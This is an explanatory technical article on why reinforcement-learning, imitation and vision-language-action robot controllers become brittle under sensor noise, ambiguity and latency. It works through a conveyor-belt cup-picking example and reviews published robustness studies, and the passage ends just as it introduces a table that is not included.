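# Why reinforcement learning and generative models fail in noisy, ambiguous, real-time physical conditions

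## What a learned controller does and what makes it brittle

A learned controller is a computer program that operates a machine, such as a car, a walking robot or a robot arm, using behaviour it learned in training rather than rules an engineer wrote by hand. Many learned controllers do a task almost perfectly in the conditions they trained in, then lose most of that skill after a change a person would hardly notice, such as the camera being knocked a centimetre to the left or the computer responding a tenth of a second later than usual. Engineers call this brittleness. Its several causes all act on the loop in which the controller works and the average that its training maximised.

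### The control loop

A robot's sensors measure its body and surroundings, a program computes an action from the measurements, and motors carry the action out. The robot repeats this loop many times a second. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that success in such a loop depends on what physically happens. A program can produce a plausible sequence of movements and still fail to pick up a cup.

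A thermostat measures the temperature of a house and reacts to it, so it can correct for an open window, whereas a boiler on a timer burns for an hour whatever the temperature. Feedback like the thermostat's makes delicate physical work possible. It also means that each action changes what the sensors measure next, so a controller partly produces its own inputs, including bad ones.

In the control loop, the state is the actual condition of the machine and its surroundings, and the observation is what the sensors measure of it. The action is what the machine does next, and the policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy as π(a | h, c), the probability of each action a, given the history h of observations and actions so far and a task description c, such as a spoken instruction. Many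 policies use only the latest observation instead of the history.

For example, a robot arm might pick cups off a conveyor belt and put them in a crate. The cups move at 0.2 metres a second, and a camera above the belt takes 30 frames a second. If the gripper closes more than 2 centimetres from the cup's actual position, it misses the cup or knocks it over. A cup travels about 7 millimetres between frames and 2 centimetres in three frames, or a tenth of a second. A delay of a tenth of a second would therefore use up the whole 2-centimetre margin, which has to cover all the errors in position and timing combined.

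The state here includes the position, speed and weight of every cup and the angle of every joint in the arm. The observation is an image and some joint readings. It doesn't include a cup's weight, or its speed if the policy uses one image at a time.

The figures are invented but typical. *SWEEP-Bench* (Honda, Sakamoto et al., 2026), a set of simulated conveyor tasks for testing robot policies, runs its belt at 0.10 to 0.40 metres a second and supplies 20 images a second. *Long-WAM* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) has a real humanoid robot grasp cups from a belt moving at 0.075 metres a second. Researchers like the task because a policy that only recognises objects does badly at it. *ForeTime-VLA* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the right movement depends on when the object will come within reach and when the gripper should close, as well as on what the camera shows now.

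### Three ways to train a policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a classic survey, define it as the problem of learning behaviour through trial-and-error interaction with a changing environment. The engineer chooses a reward, say one point for each cup in the crate and minus one for each cup on the floor. The policy makes an attempt, the training algorithm adds up the reward, and it adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Then it does this again, a great many times, often in a simulator, because attempts on a real robot cost time and wear out the machine. The quantity to maximise is the expected sum of rewards over an attempt:

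J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(x_t, a_t) ]

Here R is the reward for taking action a_t in state x_t, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that can vary by chance. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes one part of that average explicit. Each attempt takes place in some context, such as a particular camera angle or road surface, and the training score is the mean over the contexts drawn during training.

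Imitation learning trains the policy on a teacher's actions instead of a reward. A person steers the arm by remote control through hundreds of picks while a computer records each observation and the person's action. Training then adjusts the policy to match the recorded actions. *HyperVLA* (2025) sets out the simplest version, in which the error at each recorded moment is the squared difference between the policy's action and the teacher's. A more general version maximises the average log-probability that the policy gives to the teacher's actions. Both versions score how closely the policy matches the recordings at each moment, but not whether the cup reached the crate.

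A generative policy also learns from recordings, but it builds on far more prior training. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence builds one. Its engineers start with a model already trained on images and text, add a large collection of robot recordings, and train the model to predict a short run of future actions, called a chunk, from recent observations and the instruction. The objective is again an average log-probability over the dataset, or an approximation to it.

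Many VLAs generate the chunk by a method called flow matching, and *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes a VLA of 552 billion parameters, gives the steps. Take a demonstrated chunk A and a chunk of pure random noise ε, and mix them in some proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

The network takes the mixture as input and learns to output the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is the squared error in that direction, averaged over the chunk. In use, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the directions it predicts for four steps to produce a finished movement. Starting from noise lets the policy pick one side when half the teachers reached round an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that minimises plain squared error on the action learns the average of the two movements, which goes straight into the obstacle.

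In practice, researchers combine these methods. According to *RL Token* (2026), copying large sets of demonstrations has become the dominant way to train general-purpose robot policies, and RL is then used to make a policy perform better than its demonstrators. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) also finds that most VLAs learn from recorded examples and that RL can refine them afterwards.

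All three are trained to improve an average. The training score, which measures reward in one case and resemblance in the other two, is a mean over the training conditions, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose that low sun shines across the belt on one training day in fifty, and that the arm picks up 95% of cups on ordinary days and 20% on low-sun days. Raising the low-sun figure to 95% would add 1.5 percentage points to the average, and so would raising the ordinary figure to about 96.5%. Maximising average success does not favour the first improvement over the second, which may well be easier. If low sun never occurs in the training data, performance in low sun does not affect the score at all.

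### What counts as brittleness

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) defines a brittle component as one that works very well within some bounds and breaks readily outside them. Establishing brittleness therefore requires measuring the success rate both in the baseline condition and after a small or ordinary change, and finding a large drop between the two.

Researchers usually express the drop in one of two ways. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* subtracts test performance from training performance and calls the result the generalisation gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which covers software agents, divides success under changed conditions by success at baseline and caps the ratio at 1. For the arm in low sun, the gap is 75 points and the ratio is 0.21. The choice can matter because a fall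 from 95% to 85% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both gaps of 10 points, but the ratios are 0.89 and 0.5.

An overall success rate hides all this. If one day in fifty is sunny, the arm's average is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 20%, or 93.5%. A buyer who reads that figure on a data sheet will expect the arm to lose about six or seven cups in every hundred. It actually loses 80 in every hundred on sunny days and five in every hundred on the rest. Two other arms, also invented, help show what is peculiar about this one.

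| Arm | Ordinary day | Day with low sun | Average over 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 95% | 20% | 93.5% |
| Unreliable | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Incompetent | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An incompetent robot arm is not brittle, because its performance has little room to fall. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy that acts at random will usually have a generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance) of about zero. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the policy also performs well in training.

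The accuracy a system needs depends on its job. Lohn calculates that a system classifying ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within one error per thousand hours, the loosest numerical target in the aviation standards he compares. By that measure, many systems that people call brittle also fail the first half of the definition.

The unreliable arm has the same average as the brittle one, but it drops cups at random, even when conditions have not changed. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately as consistency, by running the same task repeatedly. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when all or none do.

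The difference matters when a second, identical arm is placed further down the belt to catch what the first one misses. If their misses are independent, two unreliable arms together lose about 4 cups in a thousand. On a sunny day, two brittle arms would lose 640 in a thousand even if their misses were independent, which they would not be, because the same sunlight affects both arms.

Sources differ on whether brittleness includes vulnerability to a deliberate attacker. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) counts inputs chosen by an adversary as one of four forms of brittleness. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) leaves them out and assigns them to security. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) treats malicious attacks and natural variation such as sensor noise as two aspects of the same weakness. The narrower usage, which leaves attacks out, is better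 for physical machines. An attacker searches for the one sticker or light pattern that does most harm, so it makes little sense to ask how often such an input occurs by chance. With a natural condition such as low sun, an engineer can count the sunny days, measure the arm's performance on a sample of them and estimate the losses.

No formula settles which changes count as small or ordinary. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness testing under the European Union's AI Act, points out that a system is robust if its performance stays similar under small perturbations, but someone still has to decide what counts as small. Rain, for example, is ordinary weather but alters nearly every pixel of a car's camera image.

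Some changes also make the task harder for any controller, as when the belt runs at twice the speed and every arm drops more cups. Jensen and colleagues conclude that robustness is relative to how well another system holds up under the same change. If low sun takes a hand-programmed arm from 95% to 90% and the learned arm from 95% to 20%, most of the learned arm's drop is due to its policy rather than the sun.

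Researchers also disagree about whether performance drops suddenly or gradually. Jensen and colleagues describe performance "cliffs", where a seemingly incidental change brings a sudden collapse. Lohn argues that the performance of neural networks falls off only gradually as inputs depart from the training data. Both can be right about the same machine, because a gradual decline in one component can cause a sudden failure in the task. Suppose that each centimetre the camera moves adds a centimetre to the policy's error about where the cup is, and that the gripper tolerates an error of 2 centimetres. The arm picks up nearly every cup when the camera has moved by 1 or 1.5 centimetres, but almost none soon after 2. This is a reason to measure performance at several sizes of change, since two measurements can easily fall on the same side of the drop and miss it.

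### Where the drops come from

Noise and ambiguity in the observations can hide a cup's true position or speed, so that even a good policy acts on the wrong state. Because of latency, the cup keeps moving while the computer works out where to reach. Errors can compound, because a slightly bad movement puts the arm in a position that training covered less well, where the next movement is likely to be worse. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in use and those in the training data, puts the policy in situations where its training did not determine what it should do. A policy trained by RL in a simulator may depend on details of friction or timing that differ on the real belt. A generative model may produce movements that look likely without an accurate internal representation of how cups and belts behave. A general-purpose AI model controlling the arm may contain a lot of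 information about cups but still estimate distances too coarsely, or respond too slowly, to pick one up. Training hardly covers some rare events, and these do the most damage when the system fails to detect that the situation is unfamiliar and continues instead of stopping.

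## Noise and ambiguity in what the sensors report

Sensors can mislead a policy through noise, which is random error in a reading, or through ambiguity, which occurs when one observation fits several states that call for different actions. Noise makes a cup 30 centimetres from the gripper appear 29 centimetres away in one frame and 31 in the next. Ambiguity arises when an opaque cup looks the same from the side whether it is full or empty, because the arm has to carry a full cup slowly and keep it level. More readings of the same kind reduce the effect of noise but do not resolve ambiguity. A hundred more images from the same angle would fix the position of a stationary cup precisely, but would not show what was in it.

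### Noise, bias, drift and dropout

The position z_t that the camera reports for a cup at time t has three parts:

z_t = x_t + b_t + ε_t

Here x_t is the true position and ε_t is random noise, which takes a new value in every frame and averages to zero. The term b_t is systematic error. It is called bias if it stays constant, as when someone knocks the camera and every cup appears a centimetre too far left. It is called drift if it changes slowly, as when the camera's mount bends while warming up. In a dropout, the reading is missing or meaningless, for example because a hand passes in front of the lens.

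Averaging n readings divides the typical size of the random error by √n if the errors in different frames are independent, but it does not reduce a bias. An unknown bias is like ambiguity in this respect, because the same image could show a cup at one spot under a straight camera or a cup a centimetre away under a crooked one. Removing the bias requires a different kind of reading, such as an image of a mark painted at a known place beside the belt.

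Averaging also makes the estimate lag when objects move. Suppose that a single frame locates the cup with a typical error of 1 centimetre. Averaging nine frames reduces the typical error to 1/√9, or 0.33 centimetres. But at 30 frames a second, the mean age of the nine frames is 133 milliseconds, and a cup on a belt moving at 0.2 metres a second travels 2.7 centimetres in that time. The estimate trails the cup by that distance, so a gripper with a margin of 2 centimetres misses. With three frames, the random error is 0.58 centimetres and the lag is 0.67 centimetres.

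If the belt's speed is known exactly, the program can add 2.7 centimetres to the nine-frame average and keep its typical error of 0.33 centimetres. Otherwise, it can fit a straight line through the nine positions and use the line's latest point. That estimate has no lag while the belt moves steadily, and its typical error is 0.61 centimetres, which is larger than the average's but smaller than a single frame's. When the belt stops abruptly, the estimate overshoots for a few frames and the arm reaches past the cup.

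### Belief states

The standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete readings is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) defines it by the states s, actions a, reward r and discount factor γ of RL, and two probabilities: P(s′ | s, a), that action a in state s leads to state s′, and O(o | s), that the sensors report o in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Because the policy receives only o, not s, it does best by acting on its whole history of observations and actions.

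A belief state condenses that history into one probability for each possible state. After an action a and a new observation o, the rule for updating the belief b is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where things will be after the action, and the factor in front raises the probability of states that would explain the observation. The ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

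Suppose that 30% of the opaque cups are full, and that the arm can lift a cup slightly and read its weight as "heavy" or "light", which is right 90% of the time. Lifting doesn't change what is in the cup, so the prediction step drops out. After a "heavy" reading,

P(full | heavy) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A second "heavy" reading raises the probability to 0.97, if the errors of the two lifts are independent. A single "light" reading would have lowered it from 0.3 to about 0.05. Without lifting, the arm does best by treating every cup as empty, which is right 70% of the time. If it lifts each cup once and goes by the reading, it is right 90% of the time.

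A policy without memory cannot carry out this calculation. It could act on a "heavy" reading while it still holds the cup, but it cannot combine readings from two lifts. Once the cup is back on the belt, the image is the same as before, so the policy produces the same action, or the same odds between actions, and cannot use the result of the lift. The usual remedy is frame-stacking, which gives the policy several recent observations at once. Three frames are enough to show a cup's speed, but they cover less than a tenth of a second, so they don't include a test lift made two seconds ago.

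Memory doesn't help either if the policy never learned to make the test lift. Li and colleagues show how this can happen, using a classic puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the correct door earns a reward of 1, and opening the wrong one earns 0. Listening first reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 0.1. A teacher that already knows the answer always opens the correct door at once. A student that copies the teacher never sees an example of listening, so it opens a door at random and earns 0.5 on average, when listening first would have earned it 0.9. RL has the same effect whenever the policy doesn't have to act to get the information during training. If a simulator supplies each cup's weight, or if every training cup is empty, a test lift only wastes time and the policy learns not to make one.

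### Copying a teacher that saw everything

Engineers create this situation deliberately. In a simulator, the program has the exact position and weight of every cup, so they first use RL to train a teacher policy on the full state, then train a student policy to copy the teacher's actions using camera images. This procedure, called distillation, separates learning to see from learning to act and usually needs much less computing than RL from images. It has produced good walking robots and driving policies.

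When the student cannot recover what the teacher knew, it learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over all the states that look alike. Suppose 30% of cups are full, and the teacher carries full cups slowly and empty ones fast. A student that reproduces these frequencies without knowing which cups are full carries a random 30% of them slowly. It treats 58% of the cups correctly (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while carrying every cup fast would be right for 70%. Li and colleagues construct a similar case with the two doors, in which no listening is possible and copying earns 0.75 where a fixed choice earns 1. The teacher's actions do not show the student the rewards, so it cannot tell which mistakes lose little reward.

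How much the student loses depends on how well its history of observations determines the state. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, define a "decodability error" as 1 minus the largest probability in the belief state, averaged over the histories that a policy meets. A history that gives a 0.79 probability that the cup is full contributes 0.21 to this average. They then analyse a simplified world in which each observation identifies the state, except that with probability δ the observation can be anything.

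If motion in this world is deterministic, an old frame combined with a known belt speed is as informative as a new one, so evidence accumulates and the belief narrows over time. Song and colleagues prove that a student with enough memory then loses at most an amount proportional to δ, however long the task lasts. Random motion makes old frames less informative. In the worst case, the state is reshuffled at every step, so earlier frames carry no information about the present and more memory does not help. The student's unavoidable mismatch with the teacher then grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, until the two have little in common. With δ at 5% and a task of 20 steps, the student would get through only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of attempts without a misleading frame.

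Real conveyor belts don't reshuffle their cups thirty times a second, and Song and colleagues call this case practically unrealistic. Their experiments use milder randomness. They trained a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid to move, comparing RL with DAgger, a form of distillation in which the teacher supplies the correct action for situations the student itself gets into. With perfectly reliable motors, DAgger did best on all three bodies and learned faster than RL. When they added random errors to every motor command of the humanoid and the dog, RL outperformed DAgger, generally by more as the errors grew. Giving the policy four frames instead of two sometimes improved RL but made no difference to distillation, as the theory predicts.

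They also found a simple remedy, which is to train the teacher with less reliable motors than the student will have. For a humanoid with motor errors of 0.2 (the standard deviation of the error added to each command), some teachers trained under larger errors produced considerably better students than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement for the dog was modest, and there was none when the motors were exact. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothness. A teacher with precise knowledge and precise motors might steer the gripper past a nearby cup with 3 millimetres to spare, on whichever side is quicker. A teacher trained with shaky motors keeps well clear of the cup and acts similarly in neighbouring states, so a student that confuses those states does less harm.

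Other remedies restrict the teacher more directly. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) lowers the teacher's reward by an estimate of how far its actions differ from the student's. *RAIL* (2026) lets the teacher act only on a representation of what both can observe, which reduced the gap in several environments. Li and colleagues train the two together. The teacher improves by RL, the student copies it, and the teacher then returns to, or stays close to, what the student managed to copy. They prove that in an idealised version of this method the student's updates are the same as in ordinary RL, so reward again determines what it learns.

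A student with memory can sometimes infer the hidden quantity on its own. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes students that use recent observations to infer properties of their surroundings that the teacher received directly. This works for properties that affect ordinary movement. A heavy cup makes the arm sag slightly during a lift, but by then the student has already set the lifting speed.

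### When two actions are both right

Demonstrations can contain different actions for the same observation even when nothing is hidden. Gao and colleagues give the example of people who grasp a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim. As with the two ways round an obstacle, training on squared error produces the average action, E[a | o]. Suppose the handle is 6 centimetres from the grasping point on the rim, and people choose each half the time. A policy that always aims for the handle matches half the demonstrations exactly and is 6 centimetres off in the rest, for a mean squared error of 18 square centimetres. A policy that aims halfway between is always 3 centimetres off, for a mean squared error of 9. The second policy has half the error but never grasps the cup, because the gripper's margin is only 2 centimetres.

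*Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021) measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to push blocks to targets in either of two ways. A policy trained on squared error succeeded in 55% of 60 trials. An "implicit" policy, which learns to score possible actions and picks the one with the best score, succeeded in 88%. Averaging can also harm RL if the policy can only represent a single preferred action with some scatter around it. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), such a policy hardly moved when it was placed between goals on opposite sides.

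Flow matching and the closely related diffusion method avoid the midpoint between the two grasps because they start from random noise. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that a flow network also minimises a squared error, so the directions it learns are themselves averages. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, the average direction leads roughly towards the middle. After that, the partly formed action lies slightly nearer to one grasp. More of the training mixtures of noise and action that resemble it came from that grasp, so the average direction shifts towards it and the remaining steps complete it. A different random start can end at the other grasp.

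This solves the problem of several right actions, but not ambiguity. If the demonstrators had chosen the grasp by the cup's weight, which the camera does not show, a flow policy would still pick one of the two grasps at random, often the wrong one. The random start also adds computing time. On Jia and colleagues' robots, flow matching took about 28 milliseconds to compute a movement, while a policy without the random start took about 3 milliseconds. Their method, which uses randomness only where demonstrations diverge, took about 5 milliseconds.

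Averaging is easy to demonstrate in experiments designed for it, but *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the view, held by many roboticists, that it explains why generative policies do better than ones trained on squared error. Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network for both. The generative policies, which used flow matching, were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand precision, such as hanging a tool on a hook. The researchers then made the flow policies average 64 of their own sampled actions at each step, which should sharply reduce success if the samples fall into two groups. On the three tasks tested, success fell from 97% to 95%, from 99% to 97% and from 80% to 76%. They argue that because benchmark datasets are small and images vary in so many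 ways, two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation. A simple policy that makes a first guess and corrects it once, with noise added in training, did about as well as flow matching.

Generative policies may not keep both options, even when their training data contains both equally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees, which works equally well clockwise and anticlockwise. Every batch of training data contained equal numbers of each. On average, a policy pushed in its more common direction in 97.6% of attempts. Eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts, and the more common direction differed between training runs. An exact calculation from the same demonstrations produced both directions about equally often, so the bias comes from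 what the network learns rather than the diffusion method itself. Zhang and colleagues then matched each demonstrated movement with nearby noise during training, instead of pairing them at random. On three simulated tasks with two options, this raised the share of the less common option by a factor of 6 to 15.

A policy that relies on one grasp picks up cups well while that grasp is available. If a cup's handle is against a wall, the policy may fail even though half its demonstrations showed the grasp it needed. Current evidence suggests that this loss of alternatives is a more likely cause of brittleness in generative policies than aiming for the midpoint between demonstrated grasps.

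### How much disturbance robot policies tolerate

*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how 17 disturbances affected VLAs in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Five disturbances altered the robot's movements, for example by adding random errors, a constant bias or sudden spikes. Six altered the camera images, three the surroundings and three the wording of the instruction. The most robust model was π0, an early model in the same family as π0.7. It succeeded in 96.0% of attempts without a disturbance and in an average of 62.6% with one.

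Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile part. Random errors of 2.5% of the command range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely. Their comparison of actions and images is rough because it matches noise levels by percentage of the largest possible value. A 5% error in every movement can put a gripper well off its target, while 5% noise in an image is hardly visible. Effects also varied widely among disturbances of the same kind. Slightly blurring the images left the success rate at 93.7%, but setting a tenth of the pixels to black or white cut it to 20.8%.

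The action results also show that a bias can be much worse than noise. π0 succeeded 63.5% of the time with random errors of up to 0.04, on a scale where commands span 2 units, but only 23.0% of the time with a constant offset of 0.03. Part of the difference is because the offset was somewhat larger than the typical random error. Random errors also partly cancel over successive movements, while a constant offset pushes every movement the same way.

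Guo and colleagues' remedy, RobustVLA, adds two goals to π0's training. For the actions, the algorithm finds the small error that most increases the flow-matching loss, then trains on both the original demonstrations and copies with that error added. For the inputs, it disturbs the image or the instruction and trains the model to produce the same movement regardless. A selection rule usually picks the input disturbance that currently does the most harm, but occasionally tries the others. The table averages the success rates within each group.

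| Disturbance | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Movements (5 kinds) | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Camera images (6 kinds) | 62.6% | 90.0% |
| Surroundings (3 kinds) | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| Instructions (3 kinds) | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| All 17 | 62.6% | 76.6% |

Most of the gain was on disturbed images, as one would expect. An image with dead pixels still contains nearly everything the policy needs, and training can teach the policy to ignore the damage, but a wrong movement puts the arm in the wrong place. The gain was also small when something pushed the arm, a disturbance that training had not included, with success rising only from 37.1% to 40.8%. Training on randomly chosen disturbances, without the selection rule or the action errors, was on average no better than the unmodified π0.

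The gains were larger on a real arm. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 25 demonstrations of each of four tasks. All the models succeeded every time in undisturbed conditions, but when the researchers altered the motors' calibration, added a neon light, corrupted the images or garbled the instruction, RobustVLA succeeded 65.6 percentage points more often than the best alternative. On the task they studied further, π0's success rate under disturbance rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65% with 100, while RobustVLA reached 92.5% with 25.

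### Degraded camera images in driving

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. The model uses camera images and the car's recent motion to predict a 64-point path over the next 6.4 seconds and generate a sentence explaining the manoeuvre. They ran it on 1,996 recorded real-road scenes, first with clean images and then with eight degradations: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and dense fog.

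With clean images, the model's predicted path was on average 2.00 metres from the one the car drove. Predicting that the car would continue straight at the same speed would have been 6.32 metres off. Dense fog raised the model's error to 2.09 metres and the heaviest noise raised it to 2.30, which looks like mild degradation.

The average doesn't show how much individual predictions changed, because a path can shift a long way without ending up further from the true one. The heaviest noise changed the model's explanation in 52.7% of scenes. In one case, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" became an instruction to keep the lane because nothing needed attention. Across all degradations, the path moved 5.3 times as far from its clean version when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same, yet the explanations sounded equally confident in both cases.

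Priyadershi and Frtunikj give these shifts as 21.8 and 4.1 metres, but each figure is the square root of the summed squared shifts of all 64 points. The typical shift per point is 2.7 or 0.5 metres. They also report that 70.6% of paths shifted by more than 5 metres under the heaviest noise, which they describe as enough to cross several lanes. On this measure, 5 metres is about 0.6 metres per point, although the far end of a path may move more. The result shows that the predictions are unstable, but it does not establish that 70% of cars would leave their lane.

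None of six standard methods for cleaning up the images, most of them smoothing filters, gave a statistically significant improvement. They brought badly shifted paths closer to the clean prediction but pushed slightly shifted ones further away. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the filters making images unlike those in training. Some of this pattern would appear with any change to the images, since cases selected for being extreme tend to be nearer the average on a second run.

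The test is also easier than driving because the model predicted a path from each recorded scene but never drove it, so a bad prediction could not lead to a worse view in the next frame. The noise was artificial and independent from frame to frame, whereas real fog or a failing sensor persists from one frame to the next.

In a follow-up, *When and How Severely* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured how much noise the model tolerates in different situations before its average error rises by 15%. At intersections and stop signals, it tolerated even the heaviest noise they tried, a standard deviation of 70 brightness levels. When following another car or keeping its lane, it tolerated only up to 50. In seven scenes that required edging around an obstacle, it tolerated up to 30, though seven scenes are too few to be conclusive. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that noise does the most harm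 where a manoeuvre needs precision, because a traffic light remains recognisable at noise levels that blur the exact edge of a lane.

That is plausible, but part of the result comes from using a relative limit. The error rose by up to 0.36 metres at stop signals and 0.34 metres when following a car. Because the clean error was already 2.47 metres at stop signals, compared with 1.75 metres for following, these rises came to just under 15% and 19%. An engineer who relied on the noise limit alone would therefore rate stop signals as the safer situation, yet large shifts were more common there. Among the cases in which the explanation changed, 11.8% fell into the two most severe of six bands, compared with 2.9% for keeping a lane.

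## Delay between seeing and acting

Even an accurate observation is out of date by the time a machine acts on it. Textbook RL leaves out this delay by treating the surroundings as fixed while the policy chooses an action, like a chessboard between moves. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version in which the surroundings keep changing during that time. They point out that researchers had made the textbook version work for robots by pausing the simulator during the computation, or by keeping the computation too short to matter. But a real conveyor belt keeps moving during the computation, and the large models that now control robots are too slow for the delay to be ignored.

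### The parts of latency

Latency is the sum of three delays, which *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) calls observing, computing and applying. The camera takes an image and sends it to the computer, the policy computes an action, and the command travels to the motors, which need a moment to respond. Averaging several frames to reduce noise lengthens the observing delay. Only the total affects the arm, so saving 10 milliseconds in the camera helps as much as saving 10 in the policy.

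Computing time depends on the model and the hardware, and running the model on a distant computer adds network time. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates of both for π0, the VLA with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how far a cup on the example belt would travel in that time.

| Where π0 runs | Computing and network time | Cup's movement |
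|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chip beside the robot | 3 ms | 0.1 cm |
| Desktop graphics card beside the robot | 31 ms | 0.6 cm |
| Small computer on the robot | 53 ms | 1.1 cm |
| Nearby server, over a 4G network | 73 ms | 1.5 cm |
| Distant server, over a 4G network | 273 ms | 5.5 cm |

### A moving cup and a falling pole

With a total latency of 200 milliseconds, the cup moves 4 centimetres, twice the gripper's margin, between the image and the action. The error grows in proportion to the delay. If the belt moves steadily, the policy can correct by aiming 4 centimetres ahead.

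Balancing is harder. Take a light pole one metre long with a weight at the top, standing on a cart that a policy moves back and forth. Gravity makes a small tilt θ accelerate in proportion to the tilt itself:

θ″ = (g / L) θ

If the cart does nothing, the tilt of a pole that is already falling grows as e^(3.13t), where t is time in seconds and 3.13 is the square root of g / L. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and L is the pole's length, 1 metre. A tilt of 2 degrees reaches 2.7 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 9.6 degrees after 0.5 seconds, or about 1.4 and 4.8 times its starting value. A pole that starts at rest falls more slowly at first, and its tilt reaches 1.05 times its starting value after 0.1 seconds and 2.5 times after 0.5 seconds.

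Predicting ahead also helps less with the pole, because the prediction magnifies measurement errors. If the camera's measurement of a cup's position is off by half a centimetre and the belt's speed is known, the position predicted for half a second later is also off by half a centimetre. For the pole, an error of half a degree in the measured tilt grows to 1.25 degrees over the same time, even when the speed of the fall is known exactly.

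### Why the latest observation is no longer enough

Suppose the arm is 10 centimetres to the left of a cup. The policy should move the arm to the right, unless it has already sent commands that will move the arm that far, in which case it should send nothing more. The observation is the same in both cases, so delay creates ambiguity even when the sensors are perfect. A policy that ignores its pending commands will keep sending corrections after it has sent enough, and the arm will swing past the cup and back.

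The remedy is to add the pending actions to the state. With a delay of h steps, the policy receives

(s_t, a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+h−1})

where s_t is the last state it observed and the rest are the actions that the machine will carry out before the new one takes effect. This restores the Markov property. Ramstedt and Pal derive the one-step case from their real-time framework, but the idea is older. Wikman and colleagues trace it to work by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht in 2003.

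Including recent actions in the state gives the agent many more situations to learn. With five possible actions and a delay of six steps, each observation can come with 5⁶, or 15,625, action histories. A neural network doesn't have to try them all, because it can treat similar histories alike, but Wikman and colleagues note that learning directly from these enlarged states is hard in practice. One reason, according to Ramstedt and Pal, is that with a delay of one step, the action chosen now affects neither the next reward nor the next state, so a standard algorithm needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its result. In their experiments, soft actor-critic, a widely used RL algorithm, did worse on real-time versions of simulated tasks than on the turn-based versions. A variant that used the known delay in its calculations outperformed it.

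Real delays also vary, and the time a command will take to arrive is unknown when the policy sends it. The usual solution is to hold every action until the longest expected delay has passed, which makes the delay constant but as long as the worst case. Wikman and colleagues instead have the policy send a table of actions, with one row for each possible arrival time, and a small program on the machine picks the row that matches the actual delay. They tested this on simulated walking and running robots, using delays recorded on a university library's WiFi. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, their method earned a return (the sum of rewards in an attempt) of 8,369, compared with 4,159 for the best alternative. When they set the alternatives to delays shorter than the worst case, their method was still the best in 15 of 25 tests.

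### Delay combined with noise

In a perfectly predictable world, a policy with an exact model can fully compensate for delay by working out what state the machine will be in when its action takes effect. Wikman and colleagues use a coin example to show why randomness changes this. Someone flips a coin at every step, and the policy earns a point for naming the side that is up. Without delay it is always right, but if its answer arrives one step late, it has to predict the next flip and is right half the time, however well it has learned.

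They then measured both effects on HalfCheetah by adding random errors to its motor commands. The percentages in the table are the error's standard deviation as a share of the command range, and each delay step lasts 0.05 seconds.

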